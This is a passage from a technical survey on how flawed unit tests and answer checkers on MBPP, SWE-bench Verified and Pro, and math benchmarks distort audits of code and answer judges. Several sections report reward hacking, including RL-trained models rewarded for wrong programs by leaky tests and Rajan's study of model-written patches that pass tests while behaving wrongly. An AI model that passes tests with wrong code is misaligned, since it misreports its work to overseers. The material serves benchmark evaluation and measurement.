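The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks they did no better than the others. On 292 tasks that neither set of runs had trained on, scored with extra tests, the models trained on the original tests ended 0.20 points behind. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance. Both sets of runs improved on the untrained model, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

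The original tests had therefore, for the most part, overstated the model's progress without making the model much worse. One reason may be that training did not teach the model new ways to pass. Untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs, and the share of rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected stayed at about 15% throughout. That share also did not grow when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, although for one of them a modest rise could have gone undetected. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks. Larger models, longer training or deliberately injected errors could have different effects.

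Zhang could also predict on which tasks the original tests would reward programs that the extra tests rejected. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. Zhang called a task leaky if some of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and used the share of such programs as the task's leakiness score. Across 216 tasks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that failed the extra tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks identically. For the two other models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. The extra tests rejected 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the tasks flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

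An auditor could use this quick check to find troublesome items before giving them to a judge. But a score of zero does not prove that a task's original tests are sound. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the extra ones, the true share of accepted programs that would fail the extra tests could still be as high as 60%. During training, the model wrote programs that exposed 74 more leaky tasks among those the first check had passed. A high score does not prove that the accepted programs are wrong either, since it only measures how often the two suites disagree.

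### What the larger suite rejects

To find out which suite was right, Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, were verified as wrong. Because programs for the same task tend to fail in the same way, the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%.

Most of the other rejections came from problems with the suite or with the task's wording.

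- Some expected answers are wrong. Task 806 asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its running maximum when it should keep the larger value, so for "Aaa" the suite expects 0, although the correct answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this task, 48 demand an answer that correct code does not give.
- Other tests use invalid inputs. Task 267 accepts only integers, but three of its extra tests pass in decimals such as 1000000.0, and programs written for integers crash. Zhang blamed the suite for all 97 rejections on this task.
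- The reference solution may follow a rule that the description does not state. Task 639 says to drop names that start with a lower-case letter. Its reference solution also checks that the remaining letters are lower case, so a program that follows the description fails 38 of 111 tests.
- A description can leave a case open. Task 771 asks whether an expression is balanced, and one test supplies an empty string. Of the 81 rejected programs, 60 failed only that test, and Zhang classed them as ambiguous.
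- Some programs give correct answers but run out of time. On task 781 the large inputs in the extra tests defeat slow solutions.

The 47.57% figure came from the last of several versions of the audit's rules. The first version Zhang reports put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, and a later one put it at 59.91%. Each revision added grounds for clearing a program, so the share could only fall. The final figure is therefore cautious, but it depended on how thoroughly Zhang searched for faults in the suite, and another round might have lowered it again.

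Earlier checks of samples had run into the same difficulty. In a blind check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. In a second check, Zhang overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. One person made the final rulings, with language models helping in the analysis, so the audit does not measure how often two adjudicators would agree.

The suite's errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang calculated the share of rejected programs that were actually wrong for each task, and the average across tasks was 81%. The extra tests were usually right on most tasks, but the few faulty tasks had many rejected programs, which pulled the overall share down to 48%. An auditor who samples outputs will encounter these faulty tasks more often than one who samples tasks.

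The shares of wrong programs for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%. Zhang audited the second model less thoroughly, so its higher figure may partly reflect suite errors that Zhang missed.

### How each suite misgrades a correct judge

We can use Zhang's counts to estimate how a judge that never errs would score against either suite. Of every 1,000 programs written during training with the original tests, about 500 passed both suites, 88 passed only the original tests, and the other 412 failed the original tests. Of the 88, about 42 were verified wrong and 46 were not.

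Suppose the programs that passed both suites are all correct, the 412 are all wrong, and the judge accepts the 46. The table compares an audit that uses the three original tests with one that uses the official MBPP+ rule, which requires a program to pass both suites.

| Standard | Programs it accepts | Programs it rejects | Correct verdicts counted as errors | Apparent error rate of a perfect judge |
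|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MBPP tests | 588 | 412 | 42 rejections | 7.1% false rejects |
| MBPP+ | 500 | 500 | 46 acceptances | 9.2% false accepts |

The judge seems too strict when audited against the original tests, because it rejects wrong programs that those tests missed, and too lenient when audited against MBPP+, because it accepts programs that the extra tests reject without good reason. The number of errors is about the same, so on these outputs, switching to 35 times as many tests would reverse the judge's apparent bias without making the audit much more accurate. The interval around Zhang's 47.57% is too wide to tell which suite would produce more errors.

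Two of the assumptions favor the suites, because some programs that pass both may still be wrong and some that fail the original tests may be correct. The 46 acceptances are also debatable, because they include slow programs and ambiguous cases that a reasonable judge might reject.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type. The two MBPP suites fit this conclusion. Both contain unit tests for the same tasks, but crowdworkers wrote one suite and a program generated most of the other.

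Audits of real judges have encountered both kinds of error, as well as simpler mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used MBPP to measure how often models reject correct code and accept buggy code. The buggy versions came from an existing collection. When an entry contained only the faulty opening of a function, the study appended the rest of the reference solution.

Farrag repeated the study with newer models and found that the released MBPP tests never ran. Each test file defined a function containing the three assertions but did not call it, so any program that loaded without an error passed. All 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 of those labelled buggy. Many of the other buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, and so failed to load. Once Farrag called the assertions, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed, and none of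 those labelled buggy did.

Duplicates made the labels even less reliable. The 533 pairs of programs cover only 91 tasks, so each reference solution appears about six times. Eight solutions labelled correct failed stronger tests, and they appear in 46 of the 533 pairs. A judge that correctly rejected one of them could lose credit several times.

Farrag asked six models for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. On the MBPP programs as released, the models rejected an average of 28.9% of those labelled correct. After Farrag removed duplicates and programs with doubtful labels, the average fell to 18.0%. The drop reflects both removals, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

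Even the audited labels relied on incomplete tests. MBPP+ had no entry for 56 of the 91 tasks, and Farrag rejected the entries for four others because the reference solution failed the original assertions or took a different number of inputs. The three original tests were therefore the standard for these 60 tasks. In another case, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect as the program it was meant to check, so the program passed. Farrag found this error only by constructing a counterexample.

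### Judges that read the programs without running them

Zhang also tested whether judges could recognise the wrong programs by reading the code without running it. Each judge gave a probability that a program was correct. Zhang scored the judges by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen wrong program lower than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

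On programs by two of the small trained models, GPT-5.6 reached an AUC of 0.96 as a judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, while ranking the programs by length alone gave 0.63 to 0.67. A third judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reached 0.79 on small-model programs. Each wrong program in this comparison had passed the original tests and was then verified as wrong by Zhang's audit. A judge that reads code can therefore catch many of the wrong programs that a three-test suite accepts.

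The results were much weaker on programs by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro both wrote four programs for each of the 378 tasks, and Zhang kept those that passed the original tests. The judges then had to separate the programs that failed the extra tests from those that passed. DeepSeek scored 0.62 on its own programs, and MiMo scored 0.64 on its own. Each scored 0.59 on the other's programs.

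Whether a judge had written the programs itself made no detectable difference. On identical programs, the gap between the judge that wrote them and the other judge was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang also did not find that either judge favored its own programs when the prompt named the author.

Zhang presents this part of the work as exploratory, and it covers programs from only two strong models on one benchmark. The small models' programs differ from the strong models' programs in more than which model wrote them, so the drop in AUC does not show that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Most of the rejected programs, 85% for DeepSeek and 78% for MiMo, came from tasks on which the same model had no program that passed both suites. A judge could therefore have ranked the programs somewhat better than chance by recognising troublesome tasks, without finding any bugs.

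The labels may explain part of the drop as well. For the small models, Zhang compared verified wrong programs with ones that passed. For the strong models, the labels seem to be the verdicts of the two suites, without the audit that had cleared about half of the small model's rejected programs. Let $v$ be the share of rejected programs that are truly wrong. If a judge rates the other rejected programs just as it rates correct ones, it can do no better than chance on them, and its measured AUC is

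$$\text{AUC}_{\text{app}} = v \cdot \text{AUC} + (1-v)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $v = 0.4757$, even a perfect judge would have an AUC of only 0.74. The last column of the next table shows the AUC each judge would have on the strong models' programs if it were as skilled there as on the small models' programs and only the labels were worse. These values come from applying the formula to each judge's AUC on the small models' programs.

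| Judge | Small models' programs | DeepSeek's programs | MiMo's programs | Expected from label errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label errors of this size could account for most of the drop, though DeepSeek did worse than these errors would explain. The GPT-5.6 scores on the strong models' programs come from a single session, and GPT-5.6 had earlier reviewed Zhang's code repository, which may have raised the scores. The true value of $v$ for the strong models is also unknown.

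There is some reason to think it is below one half. The extra tests rejected 15.0% of DeepSeek's accepted programs and 13.6% of MiMo's, close to the 15% for the small model. Yet DeepSeek passed the original tests on 95% of its attempts, and the small model on about 59%. If stronger models make fewer real mistakes, a larger share of the rejections of their programs should come from faults in the suite. But Zhang's figures do not rule out real bugs in the programs on the same difficult inputs.

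The uncertainty is large enough to change the verdict on a judge. Of the 217 DeepSeek programs that the extra tests rejected, DeepSeek itself rated 153 as more likely correct than not. An audit against those tests would report a false-accept rate of about 70%, but only adjudicating the 153 programs could show how many are actually incorrect.

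## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: tests taken from pull requests

A SWE-bench task requires a change to a large existing program, whereas an MBPP task requires only one short function. The SWE-bench tests come from the developers who originally made the change, and who wrote them to check their own work, not to grade other solutions. The tests therefore reject some correct patches that differ in detail from the original fix, and accept some wrong patches that fail only in cases the developers didn't think of.

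### How an issue becomes a task

An issue is a bug report or feature request filed with a software project. To resolve it, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new or altered tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each built from an issue and the pull request that resolved it.

The changes to the program become the reference patch, often called the gold patch. The changes to the tests supply the checker, which has two parts:

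- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. They check the fix itself.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that a patch has not broken something else.

An AI agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It writes a patch, and a program applies the patch and runs both sets of tests. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

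A developer who has just written a fix can use its function names in the tests and has no reason to allow for other names. The pull request may also address several issues at once. The tests only need to show that this one fix works, so they may leave out inputs on which a different, faulty fix would fail. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature that other files test and still pass.

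OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, notes that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests but assessed only whether tests reject valid patches, not whether tests accept wrong ones.

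SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Many of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. The 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each one supplements the issue with written requirements and a description of new interfaces, to give an agent more of the information it needs to pass the tests.

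### Correct patches that fail

Pylint analyses Python code, and one of its components draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are annotations indicating what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the output to include something like "a : String".

The original developer solved this partly by adding a helper function, `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the test file imports it at the top. If an agent's patch reads the type hints correctly but uses another name for the function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. A judge that compared the patch with the issue would be right to accept it, but an audit against the tests would record a false accept.

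The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. In the algebra library SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod{p}$$

that is, the values for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x = 0$ is always a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the example $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$.

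The pull request fixed the missing zero and two other issues with the same function, and added support for composite moduli, where $p$ is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only the missing zero. According to OpenAI, models often made the fix the task describes and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

A patch can also fail because of a smaller detail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) discusses django-16667, in which a date-selection form in the web framework Django crashes if someone enters a very large year. The tests require the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

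### How many Verified tasks have unfair tests

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the task did not describe, as in sympy-18199. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

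OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks it had chosen for being hard to pass, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. Unfair tests make tasks harder to pass, so the sample overrepresents them. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, since a model can pass an unfair test by making the same arbitrary choice as the original developer.

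Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to estimate the share of overspecified tasks across each benchmark, meaning tasks whose tests would fail some reasonable correct fix. Each model read the issue and the tests, but not the reference patch, and a task counted only if both models judged it overspecified. The two models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%).

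Aggarwal and Hu also measured the two models' error rates on tasks that earlier evidence had classified. The models flagged 89% of the tasks known to be overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine. Correcting for these error rates with Rogan and Gladen's formula lowers the Verified estimate from 23.4% to 22.5%. But many of the validation tasks were clear cases on which all three human annotators had agreed, so the models probably make more mistakes on less clear ones.

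To test the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, taken from the 30 best public submissions, and 61% of these patches passed. Some may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let faulty code through. On tasks that neither model had flagged, Claude left the tests unchanged when it had the choice. When it had to loosen them, 29% of the failed patches passed.

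Agents sometimes pass unfair tests because the original fix was in their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

A judge that has memorized the original fix may also reject a correct patch because it uses a name other than `edit_only`. The tests reject that patch too, so the audit would count this shared error as a correct verdict.

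### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It retracted that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken.

The estimate combines two reviews. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both could have missed faults there.

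The label "broken" covers tasks that can fail a correct patch because of overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, as well as tasks that let an incomplete patch pass because their tests have low coverage. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best model's pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task.

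Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which suspected faults were real. Scale AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program or its environment affects the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something that the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
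| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks in the table are 66% of the original set, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for instance to run a smaller part of the test suite. The engineers also rejected some of the suspected faults, leaving unchanged 43 of the 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits flagged in the last round.

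When a test required something the instructions did not state, the engineers usually added it. In one task, agents had to report an application by the name of its folder, so two systems returned "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, and the engineers added this detail to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to pass the hidden tests by following the revised instructions.

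### Wrong patches that pass

In the task seaborn-3010, from the Python charting library Seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data in its two inputs, `x` and `y`. The original test covers only cases where both inputs have missing data. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only `x` had missing data.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this case by having GPT-4o write extra tests. When a patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined the difference. The project found 345 wrong patches that had passed: 169 on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run subset of 300 tasks.

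Besides weak tests, a faulty log reader let wrong patches pass. SWE-bench reads results from the text log that the tests print, and the reader mishandled results that ran over two lines. Fixing it exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified and 64 on Lite, some of which the extra tests also caught. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 rankings on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found many more. It strengthened the Verified tests in two stages. First, GPT-5 wrote tests for lines of code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. Then it wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch them.

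The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first to fifth place. All 30 systems changed rank. The UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes, because the reference patch determines what the new tests accept. In django-10973, the issue asks Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string. Twenty-five submitted patches do not, so they fail the new test, which supplies a non-string password. One could reasonably call these patches wrong, or object that the issue never mentions non-string passwords.

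The SWE-ABS researchers checked for this problem by hand and, in 53 of the 500 tasks, found new tests that encoded peculiarities of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests and reported a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the total.

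Wang and colleagues show that a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. They took three AI tools' patches that had passed the Verified tests and ran the projects' complete test suites on them, which 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from its reference patch, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one of these tests.

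Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these divergent patches and considered only 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. One of the incorrect patches, for sympy-22714, was meant to stop a geometry function from wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates. It switched off the check in the affected mode, so the function accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. The researchers estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

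*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the share of tasks whose tests can accept a wrong patch. A language model tried to write such patches for 49 Verified tasks, and Rajan compared each patch that passed the tests with the reference patch on a range of inputs. The tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, so the measured share depends on the model as well as the tests.

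The comparison with the reference patch lowered the first of these figures from the 28.6%, or 14 tasks, reported in an earlier version of the study. On three of those tasks, the supposed exploits were the correct fix. Even the lower figure may include valid alternatives. If only inputs that the issue describes count, the figure drops to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Rajan also examined patches used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference patch, and 19.4% of them gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these differences and classed 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. It classed most of the other differences as harmless, such as differences in ordering or formatting.

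The next table compares the estimates and adds one from *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that asks for machine-checked proofs along with the code.

| Study | Patches that had passed their tests | What counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Proof* | Patches for Verified | A new test fails on the patch and passes on the reference patch | 26.8% |
| SWE-ABS | 30 leading systems on Verified | The patch fails the strengthened suite | 19.8% |
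| Wang and colleagues | Three tools on Verified | The patch fails the full developer tests, or inspection finds it certainly wrong | About 11% |
| Rajan | Training data that differed from the reference patch | It differs on a case in the issue, and a model's review finds a wrong fix | 6.9% |

The studies cover different patches, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, but the two studies that relied on automated tests alone report the highest shares. In an audit, a judge that made no mistakes on such patches would appear to reject between 7% and 27% of the correct ones, depending on which figure is closest to the truth.

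### What "correct" means to a maintainer

Besides passing the tests and resolving the issue, a patch can be judged by whether the project's maintainers would merge it into their code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them.

The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To estimate that inconsistency, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68%.

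Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. If "correct" means that a patch does what the issue asks, only the functional failures are false accepts by the tests, so the result does not imply a 50% error rate for the tests. METR adds that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after a review.

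A judge's instructions therefore have to match the standard in the audit. Suppose a judge is told to decide whether a maintainer would merge a patch, and it rejects one that works but is badly written. The patch passes the tests, so the audit records a wrong rejection even though the judge followed its instructions. Maintainers' decisions would be a better standard for that judge, but a noisy one, since maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that other maintainers had already accepted.

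METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and only 1 of the 27 issues involved had a valid patch. With so few issues, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but it comes from tasks selected because a strong model kept failing them. The maintainers knew that the patches in METR's main review had passed automated tests, which may have made them less likely to look for bugs.

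### A judge that audits the tests

In May 2026 the data company Datacurve used a language-model judge to check the tests, the reverse of the usual audit. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and the judge assessed whether each patch solved the problem.

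Datacurve reported 8.5% wrong acceptances and 24% wrong rejections by the SWE-bench Pro tests, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. VentureBeat wrote that the Pro tests rejected correct implementations 24% of the time, which would make this a false-reject rate, calculated over correct patches only. Datacurve does not describe the figures as conditional rates, so they are more likely shares of all trials. If so, the judge disagreed with the tests on 32.5% of the Pro trials.

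Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was promoting DeepSWE as a rival. The judge also saw the tests' output, so its verdicts were not independent of the tests. The 24% would be too low if the judge deferred to failed tests and so missed some wrong rejections, and too high if it accepted plausible but incorrect patches. The disagreements alone are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

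OpenAI's human review provides some support for the Pro figures. Its engineers found 34.1% of the tasks broken. Low test coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the other 24.7% mostly had faults that make correct patches fail. These numbers are close to Datacurve's 8.5% for wrong acceptances and 24% for wrong rejections, but OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted attempts. Some patches for an unfair task are wrong anyway, so the share of attempts wrongly rejected should be smaller than the share of tasks that are unfair. Both reviews nevertheless suggest that the original Pro tests rejected correct patches more often than they accepted wrong ones.

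The low error rates for DeepSWE are less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the benchmark as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written checks of a program's behaviour, which should avoid problems like the import in pylint-4551. Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches with their reference patches and confirmed that 12 were wrong, or 0.9%. But Rajan also cites TestJack, a project that refuted 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts with newly generated tests. The two projects used different models, attempts and rules for confirming an error.

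Judges can also be poor at assessing tests. In another of Rajan's experiments, a judge had to decide whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong. Some of the tests rejected the reference patch, and others accepted the wrong patch they were meant to catch.

### Why an accurate judge looks lenient

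An ordinary audit would have counted the disagreements Datacurve found as judge errors. Suppose Datacurve's figures are right and are shares of all trials, and that 500 of 1,000 patches are truly correct. The tests would then reject 240 correct patches and 415 wrong ones. A perfect judge would accept the 240 correct patches, so the audit would show it wrongly accepting 36.6% of the 655 patches the tests rejected.

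The next table repeats the calculation for a policy that is right 80% of the time, and for Datacurve's figures interpreted as conditional rates. It uses the formulas for a perfect judge from the earlier section on measured accuracy.

| Meaning of the 8.5% and 24% | Patches truly correct | Apparent false-accept rate | Apparent false-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of all trials | 50% | 36.6% | 24.6% |
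| Shares of all trials | 80% | 67.6% | 13.2% |
| Conditional rates | 50% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Conditional rates | 80% | 51.2% | 2.7% |

On either reading, the perfect judge seems more prone to accept wrong patches than to reject correct ones, especially when the policy is strong. An auditor who responded by making the judge stricter would teach it to reject correct patches.

A rough calculation for Verified gives a similar result. The 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied failed about 3,800 of their 15,000 attempts, and about 1,330 of those failures passed the loosened tests. If all 1,330 patches are correct, a perfect judge would have an apparent false-accept rate of about 35%. That is probably too high, because many patches passed the loosened tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. If the SWE-ABS tests are right, the same judge would also seem to reject up to 20% of correct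 patches, so a single audit could make an accurate judge look both too lenient and too strict.

The repaired Pro tasks should have fewer unfair tests, but they leave few failing patches for auditing a judge. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of them, all but four. An auditor measuring how often a judge accepts that model's wrong patches would have only those four to work with. If the tests had wrongly failed just one of them, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-accept rate of 25%. More wrong patches may be among the 638 that passed, since Rajan found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the repaired set still accept a wrong solution.

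## Answer matching in mathematics: how correct answers are rejected

A unit test runs a program, but a mathematics checker has only a written answer to check, so it has to recognise the right answer however the model writes it. Like the SWE-bench tests, these checkers often reject correct work because its form differs from the reference, but they rarely accept a final answer with the wrong value.

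### From a written solution to a verdict

A typical checker works in four steps, and a correct answer can fail at any of them.

1. The checker extracts the final answer. Prompts usually tell the model to put it in a box, using a command in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker ignores everything else. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of multi-step problems, includes a question that asks for a maximum and the points where it occurs. The model Qwen3-8B put the correct maximum in one box and the correct points in a second. The checker read only the last box and failed all eight attempts.
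2. It normalises the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. Units are harder to handle. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives the example of a torque question whose key is "6.79Nm". A model that answers 6.79 is right, because the question already specifies newton metres, but the two strings differ unless the checker has a rule for omitted units.
3. It parses the text into a mathematical object, such as a fraction with a numerator and a denominator. Words often have no such form. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, describe a question with the key "Any odd number of participants", to which a model answered "odd".
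4. It tests whether the answer equals the key. A symbolic test asks whether their difference simplifies to zero, so 1/2 matches 0.5. A numeric test allows a small gap. Either can fail if the two sides are different kinds of object. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the key is the list "16,3,1,1" and the model answered with equations: "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1". Similarly, the key may be the letter of a multiple-choice option when the model gives the option's value.

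Different checkers reject correct answers at different steps. Whenever a checker does so, a judge that accepts the answer is right, but the audit records a false accept.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing questions with simple answers. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), FrontierMath uses only questions whose answers are numbers or objects that the algebra library SymPy can represent. An audit with the same restriction would have fewer checker errors, but it would not test the judge on answers that are hard to compare.

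### How many correct answers checkers reject

Studies of answer checkers usually report precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{output correct} \mid \text{checker accepts}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{checker accepts} \mid \text{output correct})$$

Recall is one minus the false-reject rate, so a recall of 0.9 means that the checker rejects 10% of correct answers.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three widely used checkers that compare answers using hand-written rules. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and had several models answer them. GPT-4o then labelled whether each final answer matched the key. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a general-science set, and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

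The next table shows the checkers' recall on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Their precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematics set and 0.98 on general science. The last two columns give the earlier formula's results for a perfect judge, assuming half of the answers are correct and the checker accepts no wrong ones.

| Checker | Recall, mathematics (average) | Recall, general science | Perfect judge's apparent false-accept rate, mathematics | Same, general science |
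|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.35 | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 | 7% | 30% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 | 7% | 35% |

One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had $\pi/4$. Another gave the number of ways to choose four items from $n$ as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, where the key used the binomial coefficient symbol.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only strong models can solve some difficult questions, and the answers to those questions are harder to match. A false-reject rate that rises with model strength would add to the apparent drift described earlier, which occurs even when the checker's error rates stay fixed.

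Xu and colleagues studied only answers that a checker had rejected. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, graded the answers with a checker called Prime Verifier, and kept about 226,000 boxed answers that it rejected. Two language models then compared each one with the answer key and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found only one mistake.

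In *TinyV*, over 38% of the responses that Prime Verifier rejected were correct, though the abstract describes this figure as a share of model-generated responses. The false-reject rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, must be much lower. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted all of the other roughly 774,000 responses, the rate was about 10%, close to what Huang and colleagues found. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of those responses had no boxed answer and so were not accepted.

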